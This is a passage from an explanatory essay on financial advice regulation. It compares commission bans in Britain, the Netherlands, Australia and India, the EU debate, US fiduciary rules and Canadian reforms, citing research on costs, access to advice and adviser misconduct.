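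Earlier clients had also been paying for advice without knowing it. Deloitte found that 87% of people who had bought a savings or investment product through a bank adviser thought the advice was free. *How RDR has Changed the Advice Landscape* (Wall, 2017) reports that many investors whose advisers relied on yearly commission also thought this. A client who put £30,000 into a fund with the usual commission was paying £900 at the start and £150 a year.

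The ban could have made the gap worse. At those rates, a £30,000 client would take more than seven years to bring in £2,000. A 7% commission for putting the same money in an investment bond would bring in £2,100 immediately. High commissions probably made some small clients profitable to serve, and the ban removed those commissions. A client who got useful advice along with an expensive bond may have been better off than with no advice, much like the Oregon savers.

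Bank advisers had also prompted investment by people who would not have looked for advice. Some people told the FCA's researchers that bank staff used to bring up investing during branch visits. Among people with £50,000 to £99,999 in savings and investments, the share who opened a new investment in a given year fell from about 7% to 5% after the reforms. Banks had often mis-sold investments, so some of those no longer being made may have been bad ones.

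So the ban did not create the gap, but it probably widened it for people with modest savings. *The retail distribution review* (Ring, 2016) similarly finds that the reforms improved professional standards and reduced commission bias but left many people's needs unmet.

### What clients get for a continuing fee

In the FCA's interviews, people mostly wanted help with one decision at a time, but advisers mostly sold a continuing service. Firms that offered both placed more than 90% of new clients in the continuing service. Fees for continuing service grew from 60% of firms' revenue in 2016 to 70% in 2019. Most firms said clients chose the continuing service themselves. The FCA suspected that it had become the default and that some clients were paying for a service they did not need.

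In return, clients are mainly supposed to get a suitability review, usually once a year, in which the adviser checks whether their investments still fit their circumstances. For *Ongoing financial advice services* (2025), the FCA asked 22 of the largest firms for seven years of data on whether they had provided the services clients had paid for. It found that firms had delivered the review in about 83% of cases. In another 15% the client had declined it or not replied, and in fewer than 2% the firm had made no attempt to deliver it.

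The regulator saw no systemic problem, according to the law firm Freshfields' *FCA review of ongoing advice services*. Frost's *The poor practices found in FCA's ongoing services review* reports that it found some bad practice, such as contracts that did not describe the service clearly. The regulator said it would look again at the rules for continuing advice.

These results are better than many critics expected, but they come from the firms' own data and cover only whether a review took place, not its quality. An adviser could meet the standard with a short annual call in which both sides agree that nothing needs to change.

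The 15% of cases in which clients paid for a review but did not take it up may be more revealing. At 0.8% a year, a client with £150,000 pays £1,200 for continuing advice, and the review is the adviser's best regular opportunity to tell that client that something has gone wrong. Some of these clients probably missed an email, and others may have been content to know that an adviser was there if needed.

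### Targeted support

Since April 2026 Britain has allowed a cheaper kind of help called targeted support, in which authorised banks, pension providers and other firms can make suggestions designed for groups of people with something in common, as the FCA explains. A full adviser must study each client individually. A pension provider offering targeted support might, for example, suggest a higher contribution to all its customers in their fifties who are saving very little. This lowers the cost per person by spreading the work of preparing the advice over thousands of people.

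The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimates that 23 million people get too little advice or guidance, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA opens authorisation gateway for targeted support*. It expects at least 18 million to use the new targeted support service within a decade, as Baxter reports in *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026*.

Thirteen firms had applied for authorisation to offer targeted support by the start of July, up from seven in March, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026). Barclays, which had closed its branch advice service fifteen years earlier, received permission in September and planned a "carefully controlled rollout". The pension company Royal London started with a tax-free investment account and said that customers had responded strongly, according to Professional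 Adviser's *Royal London reports strong early take-up of targeted support proposition* (2026). Royal London has an interest in reporting a strong response, and early engagement does not show whether customers' decisions improved.

Targeted support can correct common mistakes, such as keeping too much in cash for decades. But the firms that provide it also sell investments, so they have the usual conflict of interest when a customer is deciding whether to invest or repay debt. A suggestion written for a large group also cannot address one customer's reasons for wanting to do something unwise.

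From June 2027, new rules will also make it easier for advisers to recommend something for a single need, such as a pension, without assessing the client's whole finances (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*). The FCA's *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions* (2026) predicts that its updated rules and guidance will let firms help hundreds of thousands more people. The change should lower the cost of advice, although an adviser who looks only at the pension may never learn about the client's credit card debt.

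### What visible prices revealed

Wealthy people, at least, will pay for an adviser when they can see the price. Most clients who already had an adviser kept using advice after the ban, and only 14% had switched to investing without advice by 2014. In other research for the regulator, most clients who had not realised they were paying for a continuing service, or how much they were paying, expected to keep paying after they found out.

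It is much harder to say whether clients will pay for an adviser who disagrees with them, because no firm in these evaluations sold candour separately from the rest of the service. Clients said they chose advisers mainly for trust and reputation, and the regulator's research found that rapport also mattered a lot. Advisers can have all three whether or not they contradict their clients.

The improvements since the ban are ambiguous for the same reason. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of advised clients who trusted advisers to act in their best interests rose from 58% to 66%, and the share who were highly satisfied with their advice rose from 48% to 56%. Better advice could have caused both increases, but so could advisers catering more to their clients because they now depend on them for fees.

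Regulators could test whether a ban on commissions makes advisers more candid by sending them undercover clients with mistaken beliefs before and after it takes effect. Researchers in Boston sent such clients to advisers, but the rules there did not change. The British evaluations concentrated on products, prices, access and satisfaction, so their figures do not distinguish a client who pays 1% a year and has never heard an objection from the adviser from one who hears objections regularly.

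## Commission bans in the Netherlands, Australia and India

The Netherlands banned commissions in January 2013, at almost the same time as Britain. Unlike the British evaluations, the official Dutch evaluation examined how often advisers tell clients to buy nothing and whether those clients pay for the advice.

*Zakelijker verhoudingen* (Risseeuw, Hoefsloot and colleagues, 2017) surveyed Dutch advisers for the finance ministry. Most had advised a client against a product at least once, but few did so often. More than 40% regularly advised against disability insurance, which replaces the income of people who cannot work. For mortgages, pensions and life insurance, the figure was at most 15%. Of all the advisers, 20% never received a fee for advising against a product, 35% sometimes did, 30% usually did and 15% always did.

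This is the closest any of these evaluations comes to a market price for candid advice, and it is low. Advisers may be keeping it low themselves. Many still think in terms of "no cure, no pay" and do not bill a client who buys nothing, so the client never has the chance to refuse to pay. Like British advisers who charge only if the client invests, they still have a reason to recommend buying something.

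Two-thirds of the advisers had sold advice without also arranging a product, but only 1% to 2% of clients bought advice this way.

### What the Dutch ban changed

The Dutch ban covers mortgages, life, funeral and disability insurance, and complex investment products. Banks and insurers may not pay advisers for selling these products or reward them in other ways, such as lending them staff. Those that advise customers themselves must charge separately for the advice, so that they cannot undercut independent advisers by hiding its cost in the product. Advisers could keep receiving commission on products sold before 2013.

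In January 2014 the government extended the ban to investment firms. According to Mondaq's *New ban on inducements for investment firms*, the firms' private clients must now pay directly for portfolio management, advice and execution-only service, in which the client buys without advice.

The best evidence that conflicted sales fell comes from funeral insurance. Under the old rules, an adviser could earn a new commission by replacing a client's policy. From 2013, yearly sales of new funeral and term life policies dropped from about 250,000 to about 175,000, yet the share of people with funeral insurance kept rising. Risseeuw and colleagues conclude that advisers were replacing far fewer policies. The Canadian advisers who moved clients between similar funds when the exit penalty ended were making much the same kind of replacement.

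The fall in other life insurance is harder to interpret because, at about the same time, the government began requiring new borrowers to pay off their mortgages gradually if they wanted to deduct the interest from tax. That removed the purpose of many savings policies people had bought alongside their mortgages.

The ban did not noticeably widen the choice of insurers. In a typical adviser's sales of term life insurance, the three biggest insurers had 55% of the business both before and after the ban. Commissions may never have been the main reason for this concentration, because an adviser has to pay to connect to each insurer's computer system.

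More than half of independent advisers said the quality of their advice had improved since 2011 or 2012, but 69% said the products they recommended suited clients about as well as before. People in the industry mainly credited stricter qualifications, closer supervision and better software for the improvement. In a letter to parliament, *Wet- en regelgeving financiële markten* (2018), the Dutch finance minister called the ban effective but accepted that its effects were almost impossible to isolate.

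### What a visible fee does to demand

Mortgage advice seems to have become cheaper. Dutch home buyers paid about €1,700 for it two years after the ban, down from around €3,000 in commission and fees before it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Commission ban cuts financial advice fees* (2015). Advisers' average hourly fee fell from €122 to €107, and they reported a 20% drop in income. Clients saved the whole difference only if lenders removed the old commission from their interest rates. Most people in the industry told Risseeuw and colleagues that lenders had done so, but the researchers could not confirm it.

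Advice can look expensive when the client sees the price, even if the advice is cheaper. Kramer (2018), in *The impact of the commission ban on financial advice seeking*, asked 1,174 heads of Dutch households to imagine arranging a mortgage with or without an adviser. About half saw prices as borrowers did before the ban, as interest rates, such as 2.60% with advice and 2.51% without. The rest saw fees, such as €2,150 with advice and €600 without.

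These two choices are almost equivalent. On a €200,000 loan repaid over thirty years, the higher interest rate costs about €1,600 more in the first ten years, and the difference between the fees is €1,550. The responses were quite different:

| Share choosing an adviser | Price hidden in the interest rate | Visible fee |
|---|---|---|
| New mortgage | 67% | 55% |
| Refinancing | 66% | 45% |

Demand for advice varied little with its cost when people saw that cost as an interest rate, but fell as the cost rose when they saw it as a fee. For a new mortgage, 62% of the people shown fees chose an adviser when advice added €1,050 to the cost, but only 52% did when it added €1,800. So part of the demand for advice under the old system came from people who did not notice what they were paying, like the naive clients in Inderst and Ottaviani's model.

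Real borrowers behave differently from those in the experiment. In a consumer survey that Risseeuw and colleagues cite, only about 4% had taken out a mortgage without advice, partly because lenders offer few such mortgages. The Dutch Ministry of Finance says many people who plan to do without an adviser change their minds, either because they realise how little they know or because an adviser convinces them in person. Only 2% of recent buyers of financial products gave cost as a reason for going without advice.

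It is unclear which clients a visible fee discourages most. In Kramer's experiment, demand fell most among people who knew more about finance. In another experiment, which the ministry describes, people who had got all four finance questions wrong were the most inclined to avoid an adviser after seeing the fee. If the second result is right, visible fees deter many of the clients who most need correcting.

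Customers largely stopped using advisers for cheap products. Independent intermediaries sold about half of new funeral policies before the ban, but by 2017 customers bought about 80% of them without advice. This is unsurprising, since advice cost about €100 and the average premium was about €150 a year.

### Advice that nobody asked for

The ban also gave Dutch advisers a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. Once a client has a mortgage, some advisers no longer bring up what would happen if the client died or lost their job, because they expect the client to resent another bill. Under the old system, they would have raised the subject in the hope of selling insurance, and sometimes the client needed to hear it.

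Advisers described a similar problem with existing clients as a Catch-22. Finding out whether an old policy still suits a client takes work, which the adviser can charge for only if the client orders it. But clients who don't know of a problem have little reason to order the work, and if the adviser does it first and tells them the result, they have no reason to pay.

A yearly subscription could solve this, but fewer than 20% of clients had one. Even so, about three-quarters of advisers said they regularly gave unrequested advice about products they had arranged themselves, and a quarter did so about other products.

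### Dutch investors after the ban

Risseeuw and colleagues found no problem with access to advice, but they mainly studied mortgages and insurance. Investment advice is scarcer. The Dutch Banking Association reports in *An innovative Retail Investment Strategy that benefits retail investors* that over 60% of private investors use execution-only services and that very few get advice. The association concedes that there is an "advice gap" for people with little to invest, but blames strict suitability rules, which the banks want relaxed.

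Many of these people have a decent alternative, because some firms offer a short online test that leads to one of a few cheap, diversified funds. According to the banks, costs in the execution-only market also fell to about a third of their previous level after the ban. A small investor with ordinary needs may well be better off with such a fund than with the advice that commissions used to pay for. But they won't learn from the test, or from a robo-adviser, that they are wrong about a share they already own.

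The Dutch government has kept the ban. Advisers may still take commissions on private non-life insurance, such as home or car cover, but since July 2024 they have had to tell customers the amount, according to the Dutch Association of Insurers' *Insurance distribution system*. Spickers and Jochem may provide better evidence on households in *Consequences of a ban on commission based financial advice*, a study of how the ban affected the quality of advice and what people own.

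### Australia: paying fees for nothing

Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms became compulsory in July 2013. They banned most commissions on new investments and pension products and required advisers to act in the client's best interests. The ban did not cover mortgages or most life insurance, and advisers could keep the commissions on products they had already sold.

In 2018 Australia's Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the finance industry, showed that fees paid by clients can be abused too. Large banks and the wealth manager AMP had charged clients year after year for advice they never gave, in some cases after the client had died. By the end of 2022, six large institutions had paid or offered about A$4.7 billion in compensation for these charges and for bad advice.

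Firms often took fees for advice straight from a client's investment or pension account, so clients could pay for years without noticing. Fees that clients did not know they were paying are not evidence that they valued the advice.

Parliament responded by ending the remaining commissions on old investments from January 2021. Since July 2021, advisers have also needed the client's written consent every year to keep charging for ongoing advice. A fee that clients must renew each year is much better evidence that they want the service.

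The number of advisers in Australia fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to under 16,000 five years later. The commission ban is unlikely to be the main cause, since it was more than five years old when the fall began. The big banks were leaving the business after the inquiry, and the government had introduced an exam and stricter education requirements. Losing the old commissions probably also persuaded some advisers to retire.

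The advisers who remain mostly serve people with substantial savings. By 2023 the median client was paying almost A$4,000 a year, whereas people without an adviser typically say in surveys that they would pay a few hundred dollars. As in Britain, these answers are hypothetical, but that alone cannot explain such a large difference.

Australia's recent reforms are meant to make advice cheaper. A law passed in 2024 simplified the consent forms and clarified when a pension fund may pay an adviser from a member's account. The government also proposed a new class of adviser, with lower qualifications, who could work for banks, insurers and pension funds and answer clients' simpler questions. Like Britain's targeted support, this would lower the price by relying on firms that have products to sell.

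### India: commissions by another route

In August 2009 India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), stopped mutual funds from charging investors an entry fee. Funds had typically taken about 2.25% of each purchase to pay the distributor, which might be a bank, a broker or a self-employed agent. Clients were now supposed to agree a fee with the distributor and pay it separately.

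If distributors had been selling funds mainly for these commissions, the funds that used to charge the most should have lost the most business after the ban. Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues (2017) tested this in *On the impact of regulating commissions* by comparing funds that had charged high and low distribution fees. Suppose that inflows fell from 100 to 80 at the high-fee funds and from 100 to 82 at the low-fee funds. Only the difference of 2 could then be due to the ban, and the rest of the fall would have some other cause, such as a weak stock market.

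The study found no evidence that the ban reduced the flow of money into funds. The researchers think it more likely that fund companies kept paying brokers substantial commissions out of other revenue than that clients wanted the funds anyway. If so, commissions continued despite the ban, and the study does not show what happens without them.

Regulators have since closed some of these routes. *Do changes in distributors' incentive structure drive mutual fund flows?* (2023) describes two restrictions on upfront commissions, first a partial ban by the industry body and then a complete ban by the regulator. Exit charges cannot pay for commissions either, because according to SEBI they go back into the fund. Distributors may still earn an annual commission for as long as the client holds the fund.

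The results were clearer in Israel, which cut commissions in 2013 by different amounts for different types of fund. Sokolinski (2022), in *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice*, found that fund charges fell substantially and inflows increased. Inflows were 35% larger for funds with price-sensitive investors. Lower commissions therefore need not reduce investment, at least when funds pass the savings on. But Israel did not abolish commissions, so its investors did not have to start paying for advice.

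Indian investors can also avoid commissions. Since January 2013 every mutual fund has had to offer a "direct" plan, which holds the same investments but costs less each year because it pays no distributor. Direct plans now hold nearly half of the industry's assets. However, companies and other institutions own much of that money, and individuals who buy direct plans through an app may receive no advice.

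Fee-only advice is rare in India, which has about a thousand registered investment advisers for 1.4 billion people. These advisers charge clients fees and may not take commissions. Their small number partly reflects demanding rules, so it doesn't reliably measure demand. In late 2024 SEBI lowered the required qualifications, replaced the minimum net worth with a deposit, and allowed people to work as advisers part-time.

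### The European Union's debate

The Netherlands is the only EU country with a full ban, and its government has tried to persuade the others to follow. *The Netherlands' position on effective consumer and investor protection* (2021), by the Dutch Ministry of Finance and the financial regulator, the AFM, argues that disclosing conflicts of interest does not do enough to resolve them.

Their strongest evidence concerns cost. In *Speech bij AFM Board member Hanzo van Beusekom*, van Beusekom, a board member of the regulator, told the European Parliament that a stock fund cost 0.57% a year in the Netherlands, against an EU average of 1.47%. But he also put the average commission at 0.7% a year, so, as in Britain, most of the difference could be the adviser's pay, which clients now cover separately. The Dutch banks' figures also suggest that fees were already low before the commission ban for investment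 firms. Dutch management fees averaged 36% below the EU average from 2010 to 2019, a period that began several years before that ban.

Supporters of a ban also cited a study for the European Commission, which found that products with commissions cost 35% more than products without. cep's *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets*, which opposes a ban, points out that the researchers later corrected this figure to between 24% and 26%. It also objects that the cheaper group may have included products sold without advice. If so, part of the difference is the price of advice.

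The fund industry's main argument against commission bans is that people invest less when nobody earns a commission by approaching them. *Effects of inducement bans* (2023), from the German fund trade body BVI, estimates that households in countries with a ban put €84 less per person into funds each quarter and earned no better returns. That would be a serious drawback if the bans caused it, but so few countries have banned commissions that it is hard to separate the effect of a ban from that of other changes there at about the same time.

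Both sides also overstate their case on the advice gap. BETTER FINANCE's *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022), from an investors' association, says the British and Dutch evaluations found no gap. That is roughly true of Dutch mortgages, but Dutch banks admit to a gap in investment advice, and Britain's ban probably widened an existing one. Opponents tend to count everyone who stops seeing an adviser as a loss, including people who were only getting a sales pitch.

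In 2023 the European Commission's Retail Investment Strategy proposed a ban on commissions for sales made without advice, but not a general ban. Oxera's *Improving consumer engagement with financial services* notes that the proposal would also have banned commissions for insurance intermediaries who gave independent advice. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on a final version in December 2025. It leaves commissions legal but sets stricter tests for firms that accept them.

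### The four bans compared

The table includes Britain for comparison.

| Country | Did conflicted sales fall? | Did costs fall? | Who lost advice? | Did clients buy fee-paid advice instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, sharply for investment bonds | Only slightly in total | Some people with modest savings | Mostly wealthier people |
| Netherlands | Yes, fewer replacement policies | Probably for mortgage advice; unclear for advised investing | Small investors and buyers of cheap insurance | Usually for mortgages, seldom for investments |
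| Australia | Probably, but old commissions lasted until 2021 | No, fees for advice rose | People with modest savings | Mostly wealthier people, some of whom got no service |
| India | No clear sign of it | Yes for buyers of direct plans | No measured loss | Rarely |

Some of these differences have little to do with the bans. Dutch people are more willing to pay for advice partly because their ban covers mortgages, which most home buyers need, and because the tax deduction for interest makes choosing a mortgage complicated. Kramer notes that the British and Australian bans exclude mortgages. The fees Dutch borrowers pay are therefore poor evidence that Australian savers would pay for advice on shares.

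Pensions also affect how much people depend on advisers. About 85% of Dutch workers invest through a workplace scheme, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance and AFM, so many of those who never see an investment adviser still have a diversified pension. Australian employers must also pay into pensions, but members usually have individual accounts and have to decide how to draw the money out, which creates more work for advisers. Members can often pay for advice from the account, and probably notice the fee less than if they paid it directly. Most Indians have no comparable pension, so losing a distributor could mean not investing at all.

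The role of banks also varies. Their withdrawal accounts for much of the fall in adviser numbers in Britain and Australia. Risseeuw and colleagues, citing Oxera's *Regulating remuneration systems* (2015), say that bans on independent advisers' commissions had little effect in Denmark and Finland mainly because few people there used such advisers to begin with.

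## Fiduciary duty and fee-only advice in North America

The United States and Canada still allow commissions on most investments. Both have tried to improve advice mainly by raising the standards that advisers must meet. Many fee-only advisers think this does not go far enough, while brokers and insurers argue that the higher standards already leave small savers without advice.

### The argument over commissions

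Critics of commissions first note that brokers and investment advisers often do the same job. Laby (2012) points out in *Selling Advice and Creating Expectations* that most people see little difference between the two, although the law held brokers to a weaker standard. Clients who cannot tell a broker from a fiduciary have no reason to be more wary of the broker's advice.

The products that brokers sell also tend to be worse. Reuter and Schoar cite a 2009 study by Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano, which found that funds sold through brokers did worse than funds sold directly to investors, even before subtracting the charges that pay the brokers. In 2013 Christoffersen, Evans and Musto found that funds that paid brokers more attracted more money, and that this money later earned poor returns.

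Reformers often say that conflicts of interest cost Americans $17 billion a year, a figure repeated in ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018). The White House's Council of Economic Advisers calculated the figure in 2015 by estimating that conflicted advice lowers returns by 1 percentage point on $1.7 trillion of retirement savings. The estimate relies heavily on comparisons with funds that people buy without a broker. It overstates the harm if many of the brokers' clients would otherwise have left their money in cash.

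Defenders of commissions say small savers will not pay a visible fee. Someone with $10,000 may refuse to pay $600 for two hours of advice but accept a fund with a 5% sales charge. The charge is $500 if they buy the fund and nothing if they don't. In a model by Stoughton, Wu and Zechner, payments from fund companies to advisers can subsidise advice for smaller investors, although they also raise investors' costs and lower their returns.

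Reuter and Schoar add that some clients do not realise advice must cost something, so an honest adviser may have to hide the price to compete. According to a Cerulli survey reported by the trade magazine Financial Advisor, most investors in their 60s and 70s either did not know what they paid for advice or wrongly thought it was free. Critics can call hiding the price deception, and defenders can reply that many of these clients would go without advice if they saw the bill. The disagreement depends largely on what clients would do without a broker.

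### Conflicts in a percentage fee

Facciolo (2015) argues that the American debate wrongly focused on who should be a fiduciary instead of on the particular practices that create conflicts. Percentage fees support this argument, because they too create conflicts and fiduciaries commonly charge them.

Suppose a client has a 6.5% mortgage and a $100,000 portfolio that includes $40,000 of bonds yielding 4.5%. After a 1% advisory fee the bonds earn 3.5%, so selling them to repay part of the mortgage would save the client about $1,200 a year before tax, with no investment risk. The adviser would lose $400 a year in fees. An adviser might honestly recommend keeping shares, which could earn more than 6.5%, but keeping the bonds is much harder to justify unless the client may need the cash.

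A similar conflict arises when an American changes jobs and can either leave retirement savings in the old employer's plan, usually a 401(k), or move them to an individual account, which is called a rollover. An adviser who charges 1% a year might earn $3,000 a year from a $300,000 rollover and nothing if the money stays in the plan. A broker may earn a commission on the rollover, so both have a reason to recommend it.

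Reuter and Schoar cite Boyson's finding that the SEC fined many firms registered as both brokers and investment advisers for collecting commissions on funds in accounts for which clients already paid a percentage fee.

The effect of fiduciary duty also depends on who enforces it. In 2012 most mid-size investment advisers moved from federal to state supervision, while their fiduciary duty stayed the same. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar found that these advisers' annual complaint rate rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, or 30% to 40% of the average rate, compared with advisers who stayed under the SEC. The increase was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources.

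### The American rules

The US Department of Labor oversees advice on retirement savings, and since 1975 it has used a five-part test to decide who is a fiduciary. Sidley's *Out With the New, In With the Old* (2026) explains that advisers meet the test only if they recommend investments, do so regularly, and tailor the advice to the client's needs, and if both sides understand that the advice will be a primary basis for the client's decisions. A broker who recommends a single rollover can easily fall outside this test, even though the rollover may be the client's largest financial decision.

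The US Department of Labor has tried twice to broaden the definition of a fiduciary. It issued the first rule in April 2016, and a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2018. The SEC then adopted Regulation Best Interest for brokers in 2019, and all 50 states have since adopted best-interest standards for annuity sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). The department's second rule, issued in 2024, would have applied fiduciary duty to one-time rollover advice. Insurers objected that the extra liability would make these transactions more expensive and hurt savers.

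Two Texas courts suspended the 2024 rule before it took effect and struck it down in March 2026. The US Department of Labor (2026) then restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans to write another rule. The test was still in force in July, according to Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026).

A broker who gives one-time advice on a rollover is usually not a fiduciary under federal pension law, but still has to follow Regulation Best Interest. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and FINRA Enforcement Trends for Broker-Dealers* (2026) lists that regulation among the core risks for brokers. According to White & Case's *New priorities for 2026*, SEC examiners check how firms handle conflicts and whether the firms considered reasonable alternatives, particularly for complex products such as variable annuities. But Regulation Best Interest applies to recommendations,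 so a broker who says nothing about a client's favourite share has probably not broken it.

### What a stricter duty changes

The 2016 rule affected sales before it became final because firms had begun to prepare for it. Egan, Ge and Tang compared sales of variable annuities in the first quarter of 2015, just before the department proposed the rule, with sales in the first quarter of 2016. Variable annuities are insurance contracts whose value depends on investment funds, and they often pay brokers high commissions. Total sales fell 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, while sales of the most expensive annuities fell 52%, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*.

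Sales of expensive variable annuities fell much more than sales of cheaper ones. A weak stock market does not easily explain this difference, although it might have reduced sales of all variable annuities. Brokers are also unlikely to have changed their minds about the expensive products within a year, so conflicts of interest probably explain many of the earlier sales.

Reuter and Schoar report that the market share of fixed index annuities, which protect against market losses and pay interest linked to a share index, rose from 27% to 47%. They say this helped raise clients' risk-adjusted returns sharply. Advisers usually earn commissions on these annuities too, so clients got better products even though their advisers still had a conflict of interest.

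State courts disagree about whether brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, which start paying an income at a later date. Where brokers owed the duty, clients' risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher. On $100,000 that would otherwise grow at 5% a year, this adds about $3,900 over ten years.

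The duty also reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16%. An earlier version of the study, which Reuter and Schoar describe, found no difference in the number of annuities sold, although critics of stricter rules would expect the drop in entry to leave some clients without advice. The remaining firms seem to have picked up the business.

The duty may have improved advice by raising every firm's fixed costs and forcing some firms to leave, or by exposing firms that give bad advice to costly lawsuits. Bhattacharya and colleagues find evidence of both. Higher fixed costs could eventually drive out good advisers as well as bad ones, but in their simulations advice keeps improving as the duty gets stricter.

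The data came from one large financial company and cover only annuities that clients bought, so they cannot show how often fiduciaries advised against buying an annuity at all. Such advice would be a clearer sign of candour than recommending a better annuity.

### Conflicted advice compared with none

The Oregon retirement plan provides the strongest evidence for conflicted advice. Chalmers and Reuter used characteristics such as age, pay and education to predict which members would want a broker. Among members likely to want one, they compared those who had a broker with similar members who didn't. Those with brokers held portfolios with a beta about 0.5 higher. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the stock market, and is about 0 for cash and 1 for the whole market. If shares return 6 percentage points a year more than cash, an extra 0.5 of beta adds about 3 percentage points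 a year to the expected return, which would cover most brokers' charges.

That advantage disappeared once the plan offered target date funds. But Reuter and Schoar point out that, outside workplace plans, people who lose their adviser usually end up not investing.

In 2001, five of Canada's ten provinces began requiring firms that sold only mutual funds to join a new industry regulator. Each firm had to appoint a compliance officer and hold a minimum amount of capital, and its advisers had to recommend suitable investments and treat clients fairly. These rules were weaker than an American fiduciary duty and did not ban commissions.

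*Investor Protections and Stock Market Participation* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2023) compared those provinces with the other five, using a survey of more than 30,000 households from 1999 to 2004.

| Household outcome | Estimated effect of the rules |
|---|---|
| Uses a financial adviser | Down about 3 percentage points, from 35% |
| Uses a bank adviser, whom the rules did not cover | No clear change |
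| Owns mutual funds | Down 2.3 points |
| Owns individual shares | No clear change |
| Share of savings in stocks | Down 1.7 points |

Existing clients mostly kept their advisers, but fewer new clients signed up. Households held more cash and bonds instead of funds, and fund ownership fell most among poorer households.

Records from two Canadian firms suggest why. After the rules took effect, the share of new clients with small accounts fell by about 21 percentage points. New clients paid a lower percentage fee, down 0.4 points from about 2.5%, but their accounts were so much larger that the average first-year fee rose by about C$270, from C$490. Advisers seem to have covered their new compliance costs by taking on richer clients.

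Linnainmaa and colleagues also estimate that having an adviser raises the share of a household's savings in stocks by 52 percentage points. They compare the fall in stock holdings with the fall in the use of advisers, and assume that the rules changed portfolios only by changing who had an adviser. The estimate seems too high, since advised households held only about a third of their savings in stocks on average.

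Even so, the Canadian result is good evidence that regulation can hurt small savers, who may do better with an expensive adviser than with cash. It is weaker evidence for keeping commissions, because these rules left commissions in place and small savers lost access to advice anyway. The study also did not measure whether advice improved for the people who still received it.

Canada has since tightened its rules on conflicts but still allows commissions on advised sales. In June 2022 it banned funds from charging investors a penalty for selling early. While these penalties were allowed, advisers had tended to switch clients to new funds as soon as the penalty ended.

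### Advisers with misconduct records

Anyone can look up an American broker's record for free on BrokerCheck, a database run by the industry regulator FINRA. Egan, Matvos and Seru used it to study 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. More than 7% had a record of misconduct, and repeat offenders were fairly common.

About half of the advisers with misconduct records lost their jobs, and 44% of those found another industry job within a year. If the other half stayed where they were, roughly seven in ten offenders were still working in the industry a year later. Many of those rehired went to firms in counties with more elderly people and fewer college graduates, but higher incomes. Reuter and Schoar conclude that some firms seem to specialise in exploiting less sophisticated clients.

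Misconduct also seems to spread between colleagues. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham studied 477 mergers of advisory firms and found that advisers became 37% more likely to commit misconduct after their branch took in a group with more past misconduct than average.

Clients could protect themselves better by using public records. Dimmock and Gerken built a model that predicts fraud from investment advisers' regulatory filings. The 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk accounted for 29% of fraud cases and more than 40% of the money lost. But most clients are unlikely to build such a model themselves, and Reuter and Schoar note that no service turns these filings into a simple rating.

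These studies mostly show how employers treat offenders, so they are only indirect evidence about clients. Some clients notice misconduct and complain, and many misconduct records begin this way, but the complaints often come late. In *Delayed Detection, Swift Blame*, Honda (2025) measured the time between the start of misconduct and its discovery and found that detection is generally delayed.

Clients also leave advisers over frauds that others committed. A study by Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker found that after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008, people in communities with many victims moved money from other investment advisers into bank accounts.

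Misconduct is much more serious than a lack of candour, and easier to prove. If advisers can keep finding clients despite a public record of misconduct, they are unlikely to lose many by staying quiet about a badly diversified portfolio, since their silence leaves no record.

### Whether clients choose advisers without conflicts

According to Cerulli, percentage fees make up 72.4% of American advisers' pay and commissions 23%, which leaves less than 5% for hourly fees, fixed fees and all other sources. Clients did not necessarily ask for the shift away from commissions, even though it seems to have made advice less conflicted. Firms also like percentage fees because they provide a steady income and grow with the market. Hourly advice, which comes closest to paying an adviser only for an opinion, remains a very small business even though many advisers offer it.

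People who understand finance seem more willing to avoid conflicts of interest. Kim, Maurer and Mitchell surveyed Americans over 50 and found that those with higher cognitive and financial scores wanted more professional help and less "free" advice, which product makers usually pay for. Sun found a similar division when Vanguard's index funds entered new parts of the American market. Funds sold directly to investors cut their fees, but funds sold through brokers raised them, probably because the more price-conscious clients had left. Advisers and funds with fewer conflicts can therefore attract the clients who recognise their value while leaving the others worse off.

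Brokers may also avoid recommending index funds even when no commission is at stake. Reuter and Schoar, citing work by Del Guercio, Reuter and Tkac, suggest that brokers expect to lose clients if they recommend index funds.

None of these studies measured whether fee-only advisers contradict their clients more often. The closest evidence is Schoar's report that the bias in the undercover visits was stronger among brokers than among fiduciaries, but many fiduciaries are not fee-only.

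Fee-only advisers could plausibly be more or less candid than brokers. A fee-only adviser earns nothing extra by humouring a client who wants to keep trading. But an adviser who charges 1% on $500,000 loses $5,000 a year if an offended client leaves, whereas a broker who has just earned a large commission has less to lose. Reuter and Schoar warn that if most bad advice is sincere, as it appeared to be in Canada, rules against conflicts of interest could increase the proportion of advisers with mistaken beliefs.

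Records of ordinary meetings might not settle the question, because fee-only advisers and brokers attract different clients. A client who pays $300 for an hour of advice has often come to find out what is wrong with their plan, while someone who only wants to buy a favourite share can do so through a broker without discussing it.

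## What pension funds and fund managers pay for

Households may buy poor advice because they know too little to judge it. Pension funds and fund managers should judge it better, since they have large sums at stake and employ people who understand investing. They also buy brokers' research on companies and consultants' recommendations of fund managers, and researchers can check both against results.

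### What investment consultants do

Investment consultants advise pension funds, endowments and similar institutions on strategy and on which fund managers to hire. *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) reports that consultants advised on almost $25 trillion worldwide in 2011, and that the ten largest firms had 82% of the business.

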